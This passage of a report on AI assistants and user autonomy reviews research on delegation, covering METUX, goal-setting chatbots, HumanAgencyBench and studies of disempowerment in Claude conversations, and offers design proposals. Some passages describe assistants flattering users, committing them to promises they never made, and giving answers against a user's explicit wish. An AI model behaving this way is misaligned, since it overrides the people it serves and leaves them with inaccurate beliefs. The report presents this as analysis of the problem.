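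The opposite conflict also occurs, as a product can be frustrating to use but still worth having. In *Satisfied or Frustrated?*, a study of people who used digital tools to manage chronic illness, everything that stood out about the interface was frustrating. Yet these people became more aware of their health, and the experiences that stood out in their wider behaviour and lives were satisfying.

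METUX fits delegation a little awkwardly, because it mostly assumes that people do things with a product. If an assistant pays Ruth's bills for months without her opening it, there is hardly any interface or task to ask her about. Most of the effect will be on how she manages her money and on her life in general. Her answers will also depend on what she knows, so she can't report frustration about a supplier she doesn't realise she has.

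### What researchers have measured so far

Researchers also know least about the behaviour and life levels, at least for robots. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies, published from 2011 to early 2024, of how robots affect people's autonomy or sense of agency (the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results). None of the studies used METUX, so the reviewers sorted the measures into its levels themselves. Most belonged to the interface or task level, and the wording often made it impossible to tell which. Someone who agrees that a service robot gives her options, for example, could mean its menu or the job it does for her. Only two interview studies offered much about behaviour or life, and in one, older adults were imagining the long-term effects of companion robots they had seen on video.

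A review by Glawe and colleagues did not find that robots consistently increase or reduce autonomy, but two of the individual results could apply to assistants. In a survey of people who had worked alongside robots, help as needed was associated with more autonomy than constant help or none. In an experiment, a delivery robot displayed the path it predicted an approaching pedestrian would take. Pedestrians felt pressure to follow that path, though nobody told them to, and their sense of agency fell. An assistant that shows Ruth the reply it predicts she will send might put similar pressure on her, although sense of agency isn't quite the same as autonomy. The review excluded assistants without a body, so it contains no direct evidence about products like Muse and Dots.

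In *Applying and validating the METUX model in Chinese higher education*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the METUX questionnaires on 320 students in China who used AI chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao. The questions about adoption, behaviour and life worked reasonably well, but some of those about the interface and tasks failed badly. For example, four questions about competence in a task should have produced similar answers from the same person, but their internal consistency was 0.02, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

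Zhang and colleagues blamed the mixture of positive and negative statements, which seems to have confused people. When they reworded the negative ones and surveyed 189 other students, consistency rose to 0.86. For example, a statement that the controls were confusing became one that they were clear. But someone who disagrees that the controls are clear may be only mildly dissatisfied, so the new version is probably worse at detecting frustration. The study shows which questions students can answer sensibly, but it wasn't designed to show whether AI was good for them.

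Testing without human participants is quicker. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), an AI model filled in the METUX life questionnaire after reading conversations between chatbots and simulated users. Such benchmarks can compare how chatbots behave, but they can't show how a chatbot affects a user's life outside the conversation, because simulated users have no such life.

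### Five questions about a delegation

No validated test exists for whether delegating a particular task reduces someone's autonomy. The five questions below are this report's own attempt to turn self-determination theory and the evidence on delegation into a practical test. Nobody has checked whether the answers predict autonomy or wellbeing.

1. **Did the user choose the delegation without pressure?** Pressure can come from an employer, but also from guilt or a fear of falling behind.
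2. **Does she value the activity for itself?** If she does, she may lose something even when the assistant does it perfectly.
3. **Who sets the aim and makes the commitment?** An assistant can work out how to do something without deciding what is worth doing or what the user promises to other people.
4. **Can she understand, change and take back the task?** She needn't follow every step, but she should be able to find out what happened, correct it and stop it without much trouble.
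5. **What happens to her skill and to the time she saves?** Losing a skill matters more if she needs it to check the assistant's work, and free time matters more if she can use it.

Pressure, the user's aims and her ability to take a task back bear most directly on autonomy. Whether she values the activity, and what happens to her skill and time, bear more on competence and on whether she is better off overall. But losing skill can later reduce autonomy too. If Ruth gladly gives up managing the household's money and three years later can't make sense of a bank statement, she will find it hard to take the job back even if she wants to.

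The answers don't add up to a score, because one bad answer can outweigh several good ones. If an assistant moves Ruth to a supplier she has refused to deal with, that costs her autonomy even if she chose the assistant freely and spent the saved time swimming. But a bad answer doesn't always mean that a delegation costs autonomy. If Ruth lets an assistant pick her goals for a month out of curiosity, knowing she can drop them whenever she likes, her choice is fully autonomous.

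*Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) similarly argues that whether generative AI supports people's needs depends on whether they deliberately decide when and how to use it, monitor their use, and think about the consequences. This is sensible advice for choosing a career, but that much reflection is a lot for a routine task like paying for electricity. Ruth could go through the five questions only when she sets up a delegation and once or twice a year after that.

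### A bill, a dinner, a note and a year's goals

Here is how the answers might look for four of the things Ruth could delegate.

| | Electricity bill | Weeknight dinner | Condolence note | Yearly goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of pressure? | Very likely | Depends on her reason | Doubtful if she is ashamed of her writing | Doubtful if she distrusts her own judgement |
| Valued for itself? | No | On some evenings | Yes, as an act of care | Yes, as a way of deciding what matters |
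| Aim and commitment | She picks the supplier and a spending limit | She says what kind of meal she wants | She decides what to say and what to offer | She chooses the goals |
| Taking it back | Easy, given a few days' notice | Easy until the food arrives | Impossible after sending | Easy at first, harder after months of effort |
| Skill and time | Little skill at stake, a few minutes saved | Some skill at stake, perhaps 35 minutes saved | Little practice either way, perhaps 15 minutes saved | Perhaps half an hour saved, once a year |

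Paying the bill is a good task to delegate completely, as long as Ruth hears about any unusual amount before the money leaves her account. But changing supplier commits her to a new contract. An assistant might reasonably treat both as "dealing with the electricity", so permission to do one shouldn't count as permission to do the other.

Whether delegating dinner reduces Ruth's autonomy can vary from day to day. On a Tuesday when she is tired and the children are fighting, she may lose nothing she wants by handing over the whole meal. On a Sunday she may enjoy cooking but not making the shopping list. She can delegate the list and keep the rest, so it makes sense to ask the questions about each part of a task separately.

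In drafting Ruth's condolence note, an assistant may commit her to something she never decided to do. Suppose it adds that she would be happy to bring dinner round one evening. The offer is kind, but it is also a promise. If she approves the draft without noticing it, she may have to cook for the family or let them down. The assistant could still help a good deal by asking what she remembers about her colleague's father, or by telling her that her own second paragraph is fine.

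The yearly goals are the weakest case for delegation, mainly because it would save so little time. Ruth would spend perhaps half an hour writing three goals that take a year to pursue. People in the New Year's experiment acted on fewer goals when an AI had written them, although they couldn't change or refuse those goals. Ruth would do better to choose her own goals and have the assistant look up the swimming pool's opening hours.

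These answers describe one person. A user with severe dyslexia might care just as much about the note and still be right to have an assistant write it from her dictation. Someone who finds choosing goals miserable may be glad to have a list of suggestions to react to. A company therefore can't use the table to decide which tasks to automate for everybody.

### Forty minutes of cooking

The question about skill and time is hard to answer by intuition, because the loss and the gain come at different moments. A rough calculation can help. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose Ruth rates how well her needs are met from 1 to 5, and 40 minutes of cooking scores 3.6. If she delegates dinner, she spends 5 minutes checking and approving the plan, which scores 2.9, and has 35 minutes free. If F is her score for the free time, her average over the same 40 minutes is:

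average = (5 × 2.9 + 35 × F) ÷ 40

If she spends the free time scrolling through her phone and it scores 2.5, the average is 2.55, well below the 3.6 she would have got from cooking. If she spends it reading to her children and it scores 4.0, the average is 3.86, and she comes out slightly ahead. To break even, the free time has to score:

F = (40 × 3.6 − 5 × 2.9) ÷ 35 = 3.7

So when someone enjoys an activity, its replacement has to be slightly better, to make up for the dull minutes spent approving the plan. If checking the plan took 15 minutes instead of 5, the break-even score would rise to about 4.0, because Ruth would have more dull minutes and less free time. On an evening when cooking scored only 2.8 and checking took 5 minutes, free time would also have to score about 2.8, and most things she might do on the sofa would probably score that high.

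The calculation assumes that every minute of an activity is worth the same, so that a long stretch scored 3 is as good as a short one scored 5 and another scored 1. People may not experience their evenings that way. Henwood and colleagues found that spending longer on happier activities didn't raise people's reported happiness overall, which is a fairly serious problem for any method that multiplies scores by minutes. The calculation also assumes that the 35 minutes come in one piece and that nobody else fills them with work.

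A single score for need satisfaction also combines separate needs. Ruth's average could stay the same while her competence fell and her relatedness rose, and she might not consider that a fair exchange. The calculation also leaves out frustration and anything that happens outside the 40 minutes, such as her pride when the children ask for seconds or her cooking getting worse by next spring.

Weighting by time makes no sense for the condolence note. Ruth would spend 20 minutes writing it or 5 approving a draft, but its value depends on whether it comforts her colleague and whether she stands by what she told him. The method is reasonable only when most of an activity's value lies in the time people spend doing it.

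### Liking what weakens one's judgement

Ruth answers all five questions herself, and her standards may shift. If she stops cooking and says a year later that she doesn't miss it, perhaps cooking never mattered much to her, or perhaps she has forgotten what she liked about it. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility at the end of their study of Claude conversations, suggesting that people may get used to AI so gradually that they don't notice the costs until they depend on something they have mixed feelings about. They looked at conversations one at a time, so they have no data on whether this happens.

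Their study is more informative about whether people like help that weakens their judgement. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. "Actions" here includes what others do on her behalf, so the definition covers delegation. In one of their examples, someone wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she has been disempowered, even though she understands the facts and could have written it herself.

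Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill matters only when a person needs it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values, and not every act of deference counts. This is close to the distinction in the fifth question.

The researchers mostly measured the risk of disempowerment because they usually couldn't tell what a user's values were. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, there were severe risks to users' beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, to their value judgements in one in 2,100, and to their actions in one in 6,000. Mild risks of each kind were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70. Even at one in 6,000, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 17,000 with a severe risk to the user's actions.

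The AI seldom had to pressure users. They asked it for verdicts on their partners and scripts to send them, and rarely objected to the answers. This is a problem for the proposed test because a person who keeps asking what to do would probably say, truthfully, that nobody had pressured her.

These users also tended to approve of the answers, rating riskier conversations above average. When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings varied with the type of harm. They were below average if a user seemed to have acted against her values or taken on value judgements that weren't hers, but stayed above average if she seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

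People may enjoy handing over their decisions, but the evidence that they regret it once they act is weaker than it looks. The researchers often identified harmful actions by finding users who expressed regret, and someone who has just blamed a chatbot for a bad decision is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. People who acted on the same kind of advice and were pleased with the outcome wouldn't have counted as harmed.

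The result for false beliefs is more worrying for anyone who relies on user satisfaction, because a person who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to complain. Ruth could be sure she understands why her assistant recommended a certain tariff, and answer yes to the question about understanding, even though the explanation it gave her was wrong.

High ratings don't show that the help was harmful either. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows whether the same people would have rated a reply just as highly if it had encouraged them to think for themselves. Satisfaction ratings can show whether an assistant is pleasant and does what people ask, but not whether people would still approve if they had all the facts.

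### A study that would do better

Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials and for research that follows people across many conversations. They cite two earlier trials of sustained AI use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for wellbeing. Those trials studied relationships with AI and personal advice, so a separate trial would be needed to test whether people benefit from delegating errands to free up time.

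Such a trial should last at least six months and preferably a year. Peters and colleagues suggest measuring needs at the start and after 3, 6 and 12 months. Researchers could randomly divide volunteers into three groups. The first would get an ordinary assistant. The second would get an assistant that asks users to set the aim of each new kind of task and makes it easy to take the task back. The third would wait a year before getting an assistant.

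Researchers should randomise who is offered an assistant and let people decide how to use it. Ordering people to delegate a task such as cooking could itself reduce their autonomy, and the study couldn't separate that effect from the effect of delegating. Researchers should compare everyone who was offered an assistant with everyone who wasn't, including people who tried it once and forgot about it. This underestimates the effect on keen users, but it avoids comparing them with people who were different from the start.

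The trial would have to be large. For a standard trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

In Lok and Dunn's survey, people who bought time were happier than others by about 0.10 standard deviations. To detect a difference that small, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each of its three groups, or 4,800 altogether. To still have 4,800 if a quarter dropped out during the year, researchers would have to recruit 6,400. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would require only 400 people per group, but there is little reason to expect one that large.

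Participants would answer separate questions about satisfied and frustrated needs, both in their lives as a whole and in their use of the assistant. For one week in each round, they could answer prompts on their phones several times a day about what they were doing and how they felt, which would show how they spent the time they saved. They would also do a few ordinary tasks without help, such as finding the mistake in a bill or writing a short letter.

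To find out whether people would still approve if they knew more, researchers could show each participant ten randomly chosen things the assistant had done for her, including some she had never seen, and ask whether she would have wanted each one. If a participant is happy with her assistant and endorses nine of the ten, that is much stronger evidence that she has kept her autonomy than her happiness alone. Seeing the list would probably make participants more watchful, so researchers should save this test for the final round.

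Adaptation is harder to detect. At the start, participants could write down which activities they wanted to keep doing themselves and why. A year later, they would reread this before saying how they felt about what they had handed over. Ruth might find that she had meant to keep cooking on Sundays but had stopped in March without deciding to. She might also find that she had changed her mind, and the researchers would have to rely on her account. Some participants could then spend two weeks without the assistant before choosing which tasks to give back to it. That is long enough for most of the annoyance to wear off, and the tasks they kept would be better evidence than a star rating.

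Even this trial would have gaps, because companies would update the assistants halfway through and some people in the waiting group would buy one before their turn. It would also provide very little evidence about society, the broadest level in METUX, because most of the participants' friends and colleagues would be outside the trial. If nearly everyone used an assistant, for example, Ruth's colleague might assume that a machine had written her condolence note, even if she had spent an hour on it.

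## Designing assistants that save effort and leave the user in charge

A trial good enough to settle these questions would take at least a year, and companies won't wait that long to release their next assistants. Designers have to work from self-determination theory and a few smaller experiments. These suggest that an assistant should do as much of a task as the user wants, ask about the parts she cares about, and stop before it commits her to anything important. But in one experiment, chatbots helped people write much better goals and plans, and the people who got the most help were less inclined to act on them.

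### Autonomy support from a machine

An assistant can support a user's autonomy much as a good teacher or manager does, starting by considering a task from the user's point of view. Ruth may care a lot that her children eat vegetables but not mind which ones. An assistant that learns this once and remembers it will save her more effort than one that asks her to choose the vegetables every time.

The assistant should offer Ruth only a few options, since people tire of choosing, and the options should differ in ways that matter to her. A choice between a meal that takes ten minutes and one that uses up the salmon gives her more of a say than a list of twelve pasta dishes. She also needs to be able to reject both meals.

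Reasons help because Ruth can disagree with them. If the assistant explains that it chose the Tuesday dental appointment because it was the only one after school, she can reply that her sister is collecting the children that week. But Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their final decisions more accurate. A reason Ruth can check, such as a price or a date, is safer than a general assurance that an option suits her.

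An assistant avoids pressuring users by accepting both "do it all" and "let me do it" without comment. Reminding Ruth how much faster it could write her letters pushes her to delegate, and praising her for writing them herself pushes her not to.

Some assistants can help while still letting the user contribute. Chi and colleagues describe a study by Kim and Song in which people recorded reminders in their own voice. They found these reminders more relevant than a generic alert and completed more of their daily tasks, and they still didn't have to remember the tasks themselves. The crank-operated coffee grinder was similar, in that the motor did the hard part while the user turned the crank.

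In *Self++*, Piumsomboon (2026) uses self-determination theory to propose a design for AI in extended reality, which includes headsets and glasses that add digital content to what the wearer sees. Users should be able to see what the system intends and how certain it is, and to decline or override what it does. Its support should adapt to their abilities and fade as they need less of it. For delegated work, Piumsomboon suggests that the AI propose an action, wait for approval and be able to reverse the action afterwards. The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't show that people feel more autonomous with such a system.

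### One condolence note, two assistants

Ruth might use a poorly designed assistant to write her condolence note. She types that a colleague's father has died and that she needs to send something. The assistant immediately writes three polished paragraphs that call the father a wonderful man, although Ruth never met him, and end with an offer to bring dinner round. The button for sending the note is much larger than the one for changing it. It is twenty to eleven at night, and Ruth sends the note without changing it.

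In a better version, the assistant first asks Ruth whether she would like to mention anything about her colleague or his father, and adds that it can also just write something short. Ruth remembers that her colleague used to leave early on Thursdays to take his father to a chess club, and she types this in one untidy sentence. The assistant drafts: "I was so sorry to hear about your dad. I always liked hearing about your Thursdays at the chess club. I'm thinking of you." It tells her that it hasn't offered any help on her behalf and asks whether she wants to. Ruth changes "dad" to "father", offers to take his Monday meeting, and sends the note.

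The better version takes perhaps three minutes longer, and the assistant still does most of the writing. The assistant asks about the one thing only Ruth knows and leaves the promise to her. If she had replied "just write it", the assistant should have done so without asking again. It could have offered plain sympathy without promises or any view about the afterlife.

If Ruth had wanted to write the note herself, the assistant could have offered to read it afterwards. A little evidence supports not involving the assistant while she writes. Chi and colleagues describe a test of MindMate, a chatbot for reflective writing, in which students wrote better and enjoyed the interaction more when they didn't use it while writing.

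### Doing, leading and committing

People don't seem to think of delegation as a single scale from "manual" to "automatic", so one slider may not suit Ruth. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who thought a task needed more collaboration with the AI didn't want it to do less of the work, once the researchers controlled for other factors. About a quarter of the written answers asked the AI both to help and to carry out the task. The researchers therefore treat execution, collaboration, leadership and authority separately.

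Three settings would probably cover most of this: how much the assistant does, who leads, and who makes the commitment. Ruth's settings might look like this.

| Task | What the assistant does | Who leads | Who commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the electricity bill | Everything | Assistant | Assistant, up to a limit Ruth sets |
| Changing electricity supplier | Compares tariffs and fills in forms | Ruth, who rules suppliers in or out | Ruth |
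| Weeknight dinner | Plans meals and orders food | Assistant, within her preferences | Assistant, up to a weekly budget |
| Condolence note | Drafts from what she tells it | Ruth | Ruth |
| Yearly goals | Asks questions and looks things up | Ruth | Ruth |

Filling in a table like this for every errand would be tedious, so the assistant could start with reasonable defaults and let Ruth change them in ordinary language, for instance by telling it to stop asking about groceries. The defaults should depend on the task. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents wanted the AI to carry out the task in 77 percent of the answers about scheduling appointments, but wanted help or collaboration in 92 percent of those about emotional distress. These percentages come from small numbers of answers, but the difference is large.

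An undo button can partly replace an approval step. If the assistant waits ten minutes before sending a routine email, or books only rooms that Ruth can cancel, it can act without asking first and she can still reverse the decision. But she has to know what it did. One of Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had. Such proof would be more useful to Ruth than an account of how the agent did it.

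An assistant can also teach on request. If Ruth wants to know how it got her refund, it should show her, and perhaps let her handle the next one while it watches for mistakes. If she doesn't ask, it needn't explain, because she probably would rather spend her time on something else.

### Why approval becomes a formality

Asking Ruth to approve everything may look like the safest design, but it gives her a good reason to stop reading. The time she spends for each mistake she catches is:

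time per mistake = time to read one request ÷ share of requests that are wrong

Suppose she needs 20 seconds to read a request properly and one request in 200 is wrong. She then spends about 67 minutes reading for every mistake she finds, which is a poor use of her time if most of the mistakes are things like the wrong yogurt. If the assistant made a tenth as many mistakes, she would spend about eleven hours on each. So approval becomes more of a formality as assistants improve, even though the rare mistake may do as much harm as before.

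Now suppose the assistant asks only about new contracts, large payments and messages to people she knows. Ruth might need a minute to check each request, but if one in 20 needs changing, she spends 20 minutes for each mistake she catches, and these mistakes are worth catching. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if she spots every mistake she reads. But it explains why a person can want the final say, as many users do, and still press "approve" without looking.

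Designers can also make people think before they approve. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which designs like this reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people found them less convenient or satisfying, so an assistant should probably save them for important decisions. A request for approval could at least state the consequence first. "This ends your contract and starts a new one for 24 months" is harder to skim than "Update electricity plan?"

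Even quick approval has some value. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, describe a study by Lehmann and colleagues in which writers felt more ownership of AI suggestions they had to accept than of suggestions inserted automatically. Those writers were still composing their text, however, and someone who only approves a finished note may feel much less of this effect.

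### Better goals and weaker intentions

The people who got New Year's goals from an AI had no part in writing them, so an obvious improvement is for the AI to help people write their own. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) tested this with 543 people in Britain in December 2024. Each participant used one of five chatbots to set a personal goal and make an if-then plan for acting on it. The plan linked an action to a cue, such as practising the piano as soon as the dishwasher is on.

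The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five chatbots. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then left people to write their own. The second led people through the process one step at a time with scripted messages. The other three added GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which gave people tailored examples, feedback on what they had written, or both.

| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0 to 4) | Plan quality (0 to 4) | Commitment (1 to 5) | Intention to act (apparently 1 to 7) |
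|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance improved people's goals and plans even without a language model, and feedback improved them much more. Adding tailored examples to guidance alone brought no further improvement. But people who used the chatbot with the most features had a weaker intention to act than those who used the one with the fewest, by about half a standard deviation.

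The effect on commitment is less clear. Schimpf and colleagues write that the more sophisticated chatbots reduced commitment, but in their test the difference between the plainest and fullest chatbots was only 0.10 and not significant. The averages in the table differ by 0.26, which should have been significant in groups of this size, so the two sets of figures don't seem to match. With either set of figures, better goals did not make people more committed.

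Schimpf and colleagues suggest several explanations. Working out the details may have shown people how much effort a goal would take. Someone who learns that training for a marathon means running four mornings a week may be right to lose enthusiasm, and it is better to learn this before starting than months later. The chatbot may also have reduced people's autonomy, though the researchers didn't measure this.

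The second explanation is plausible because the chatbots that gave feedback didn't let people move on until their answers were complete, which for a goal meant having a clear deadline and a measurable outcome. If Ruth's goal is to be closer to her brother, having to put a number on it could feel like filling in a form. A chatbot that made the same suggestion but let people decline it might improve goals without putting people off, but the experiment didn't include one. It also didn't check what people did afterward, and a weaker intention on the day may not mean less action later.

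The researchers recommend that a chatbot first help people find a goal that matters to them and leave them free to keep it loose. They think this is especially important for hobbies, where a detailed plan can spoil the fun.

A later study by the same team, which Chi and colleagues describe, tested an AI coach for career goals. People made more progress in two weeks with the coach than with no support, but no more than people who answered matching written questions. The coach's distinctive effect was to make people feel accountable to someone. Much of the benefit of a goal-setting assistant may therefore come from its questions, which users could answer just as well on paper.

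### Asking the user for more

Joshi and Vogel's experiments tested whether people feel more ownership of AI writing when they put more into the request. They asked 31 people to produce four stories each, of 150 to 200 words. Participants wrote one story themselves. For the other three, they gave GPT-3.5, an early model, prompts of 3 words, 50 to 100 words, and 150 to 200 words.

| How people produced the story | Ownership (1 to 7) | Average time |
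|---|---|---|
| 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 5.3 min |
| 50- to 100-word prompt | 3.90 | 3.9 min |
| 150- to 200-word prompt | 4.57 | 8.4 min |
| No AI | 6.29 | 9.5 min |

(The time for the shortest prompt varied enormously, so a few very slow participants probably raised the average.)

The medium prompt looks like the best bargain. Compared with the shortest one, it recovered almost half of the ownership that people had lost by using AI:

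(3.90 − 1.80) ÷ (6.29 − 1.80) = 0.47

It also took people only about 40 percent of the time they needed to write a story themselves. Writing the longest prompt recovered 62 percent of the lost ownership but took 88 percent of that time, so it saved little. In a second experiment with 34 people, ownership stopped rising at about 4.7, even when people wrote prompts longer than the story they got back.

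With longer prompts, people put in more of the plot, and the story came out closer to what they had imagined. The added detail probably mattered, rather than the number of words. Ruth's sentence about the chess club is only about twenty words long, but it contains the one detail nobody else could have supplied. A good question may therefore work better than a minimum length, though Joshi and Vogel didn't test this.

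Joshi and Vogel tested a way to encourage longer prompts without requiring them. In a third experiment, with 156 people, some participants had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 or 60 seconds. The wait got shorter as they wrote more, and there was none after 150 words. Prompts averaged about 76 words with either delay, compared with 35 with an ordinary button. Joshi and Vogel didn't compare ownership in this experiment, so the evidence that the delay would increase it is indirect.

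Nearly half the people who faced a delay didn't change the length of their first prompt. One wrote that holding the button took "far less time and effort" than writing the stories. Most people settled on a habit during the first story and kept to it for the other three. Ruth could easily treat a compulsory twenty-second pause before approving a payment the same way, and look for her keys until it ends.

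The delay also mildly pressures users by penalising them for brief requests, whether or not they care about the result. Ruth may want her condolence note to be in her own words, but making her hold down a button because her request for a complaint about a leaking pipe is too short wastes her time.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) again reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. It also summarises research by other groups, which found that writers felt less ownership when an AI suggested whole paragraphs than when it suggested sentences, and less when it wrote the text than when it edited theirs. When people want a task to feel like their own, an assistant should therefore probably favour editing over writing, and short suggestions over long ones.

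### What Anthropic wants from Claude

Settings and buttons affect only part of what an assistant does. Much of its behavior comes from training. Anthropic guides the training of its general-purpose Claude models with a published document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a program fixed in a way that Claude thinks is a mistake, Claude can raise its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way.

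They also ask Claude to consider the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. They accept any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should simply provide it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to get better at programming. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

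This is close to Ryan and Deci's idea of being "autonomously dependent". It also fits the advice that Claude should teach only people who want to learn. But it is hard to know what a person would endorse if she thought about it. Most people don't say when they ask Claude for a letter, and those most at risk in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations tended to like the answers they got.

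Businesses that build products on Claude also have a say in how it behaves. They can restrict what it does and prevent users from changing its behaviour, within limits that Anthropic sets. If Ruth's bank offered her an assistant based on Claude, the bank would decide how many of the settings she could see.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes. They also call the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one". The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic is aiming for, but someone has to test an assistant to find out what it does.

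### Testing how assistants behave

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six behaviours that they think support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their own actions, which is related to autonomy but not the same. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote 500 simulated user requests, and another graded the answers by deducting points for specific faults.

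| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the most important missing fact | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in what the user wrote | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
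| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, a girlfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

The newest models in the test were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which companies have since replaced, so these scores are too old to use for choosing an assistant today. The table is more useful for showing how behaviour changed from one generation to the next.

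Twelve of the older models almost never asked clarifying questions, scoring under 10 percent, while four of the newest scored between 62 and 81 percent. But Anthropic's scores for keeping social boundaries fell from about 90 percent for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 percent for the Claude 4 models that followed. Companies clearly knew how to build models that kept these boundaries, but a later release could still fail to keep them.

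The results on learning are the most relevant to teaching on request. The simulated users asked the model to guide them without stating the answer, but a typical model explained the method step by step and then gave the answer anyway. This went against the user's explicit choice, which is a problem under any definition of autonomy.

The test of value manipulation uses cases similar to Ruth's refusal to deal with a certain electricity supplier. Simulated users described an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicted with an ordinary benefit like money. A good answer went along with the priority. Anthropic's models did best on the benchmark overall but worst on this behaviour, averaging 25 percent, so a model with a high total score can still be weak at something that matters a lot to a particular user.

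Self-determination theory doesn't support every item in the benchmark equally. Simulated users facing a big decision, such as whether to quit a job, asked the model to decide for them and gave reasons why it should, and the benchmark rewards a model for declining. Declining may be wise, since a model can learn very little about someone's life from a single message. But a person can autonomously ask an assistant to decide, and an assistant that always refused would be paternalistic.

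Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. They also found that people disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded a sample of the answers, each person's grades agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI grader agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. The benchmark covers only single replies, so an assistant could pass every item and still wear Ruth down with reminders over six months.

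### Who decides what is good for the user

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one optional mode that it trains and tests for people's long-term wellbeing, not just for the replies they prefer at the time. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

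To train such a mode, a company would need to know how things turned out for users. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. The cheapest way to train on wellbeing would be to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with it, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. A company could also train a second model to predict how a conversation will end from its first half. The most expensive method would be to compare whole conversations by their results.

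An obvious objection is that this is paternalistic, because Ruth is an adult and a company in California shouldn't decide which of her chores are good for her character.

Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, get a short reason whenever the assistant pushed back, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. They also limit the proposal to personal matters such as relationships, habits and hard decisions. It excludes ordinary productivity tasks, so the coach would not be involved in most of Ruth's errands.

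An assistant can also use standards that Ruth set herself. If she said in January that she wanted to keep cooking on Sundays, and by March the assistant has planned six Sunday dinners in a row, it could remind her once of what she said. She could answer that she has changed her mind.

These replies address the crudest kind of paternalism but leave hard questions open. Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults, labels and the way an interface presents a choice can still steer people. For example, calling one mode "wellbeing" and the other "basic" favors the first. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome before training starts, and people disagree about whether a calmer life is better than a more ambitious one. An optional mode doesn't help people who would benefit from a challenge but always choose the concierge, and forcing it on them would bring back the objection that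 the design is paternalistic.

The assistant also has no neutral way to choose when what Ruth wants in March conflicts with what she wanted in January. Following her latest wish may help her drift away from something she valued, but holding her to the earlier one overrides what she wants now, and she has to live with the result.

### When dependence pays

A more cynical objection is that companies have little reason to build any of this, because they may profit from users who can't manage without them. Anderson and colleagues agree that the incentives are poor. Companies that charge by usage earn more when people use an assistant more, and companies that want to keep subscribers have reason to reward whatever brings users back, even when those users would be better off using it less.

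The company's incentives depend on how people pay. On a flat monthly subscription, every extra task uses computing power that the company pays for, so it has no direct reason to want Ruth to delegate her letters as well as her bills. But it does have a reason to keep her subscribed, and a user who has forgotten when her insurance renews and which account pays for what is unlikely to cancel.

Users can also add to the pressure. Anderson and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew updates that made its models too flattering, which suggests a company will sometimes give up a pleasing product. But they also note that people who had complained about flattery complained again when the assistant seemed cold.

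Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what they train each mode to achieve, publish the test results, and repeat the tests after every major update. Anthropic's constitution partly discloses what Claude is trained to achieve. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and says that people should return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. Anthropic also describes Claude there as central to its commercial success. Both statements can be sincere, but they don't show what the company would do if making users more independent cost it money.

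Disclosure makes it easier to catch a company that encourages dependence, but it doesn't change how the company makes money. Regulators or competitors might change that if people could switch assistants easily. One feature that is cheap to build would make switching easier and also support autonomy. Ruth could ask at any time for a plain list of her regular bills, renewal dates, standing permissions and unfinished tasks, in a form that she or another company's assistant could use. She might never ask for it, but the option would let her stop using the assistant without losing track of which bills were due.
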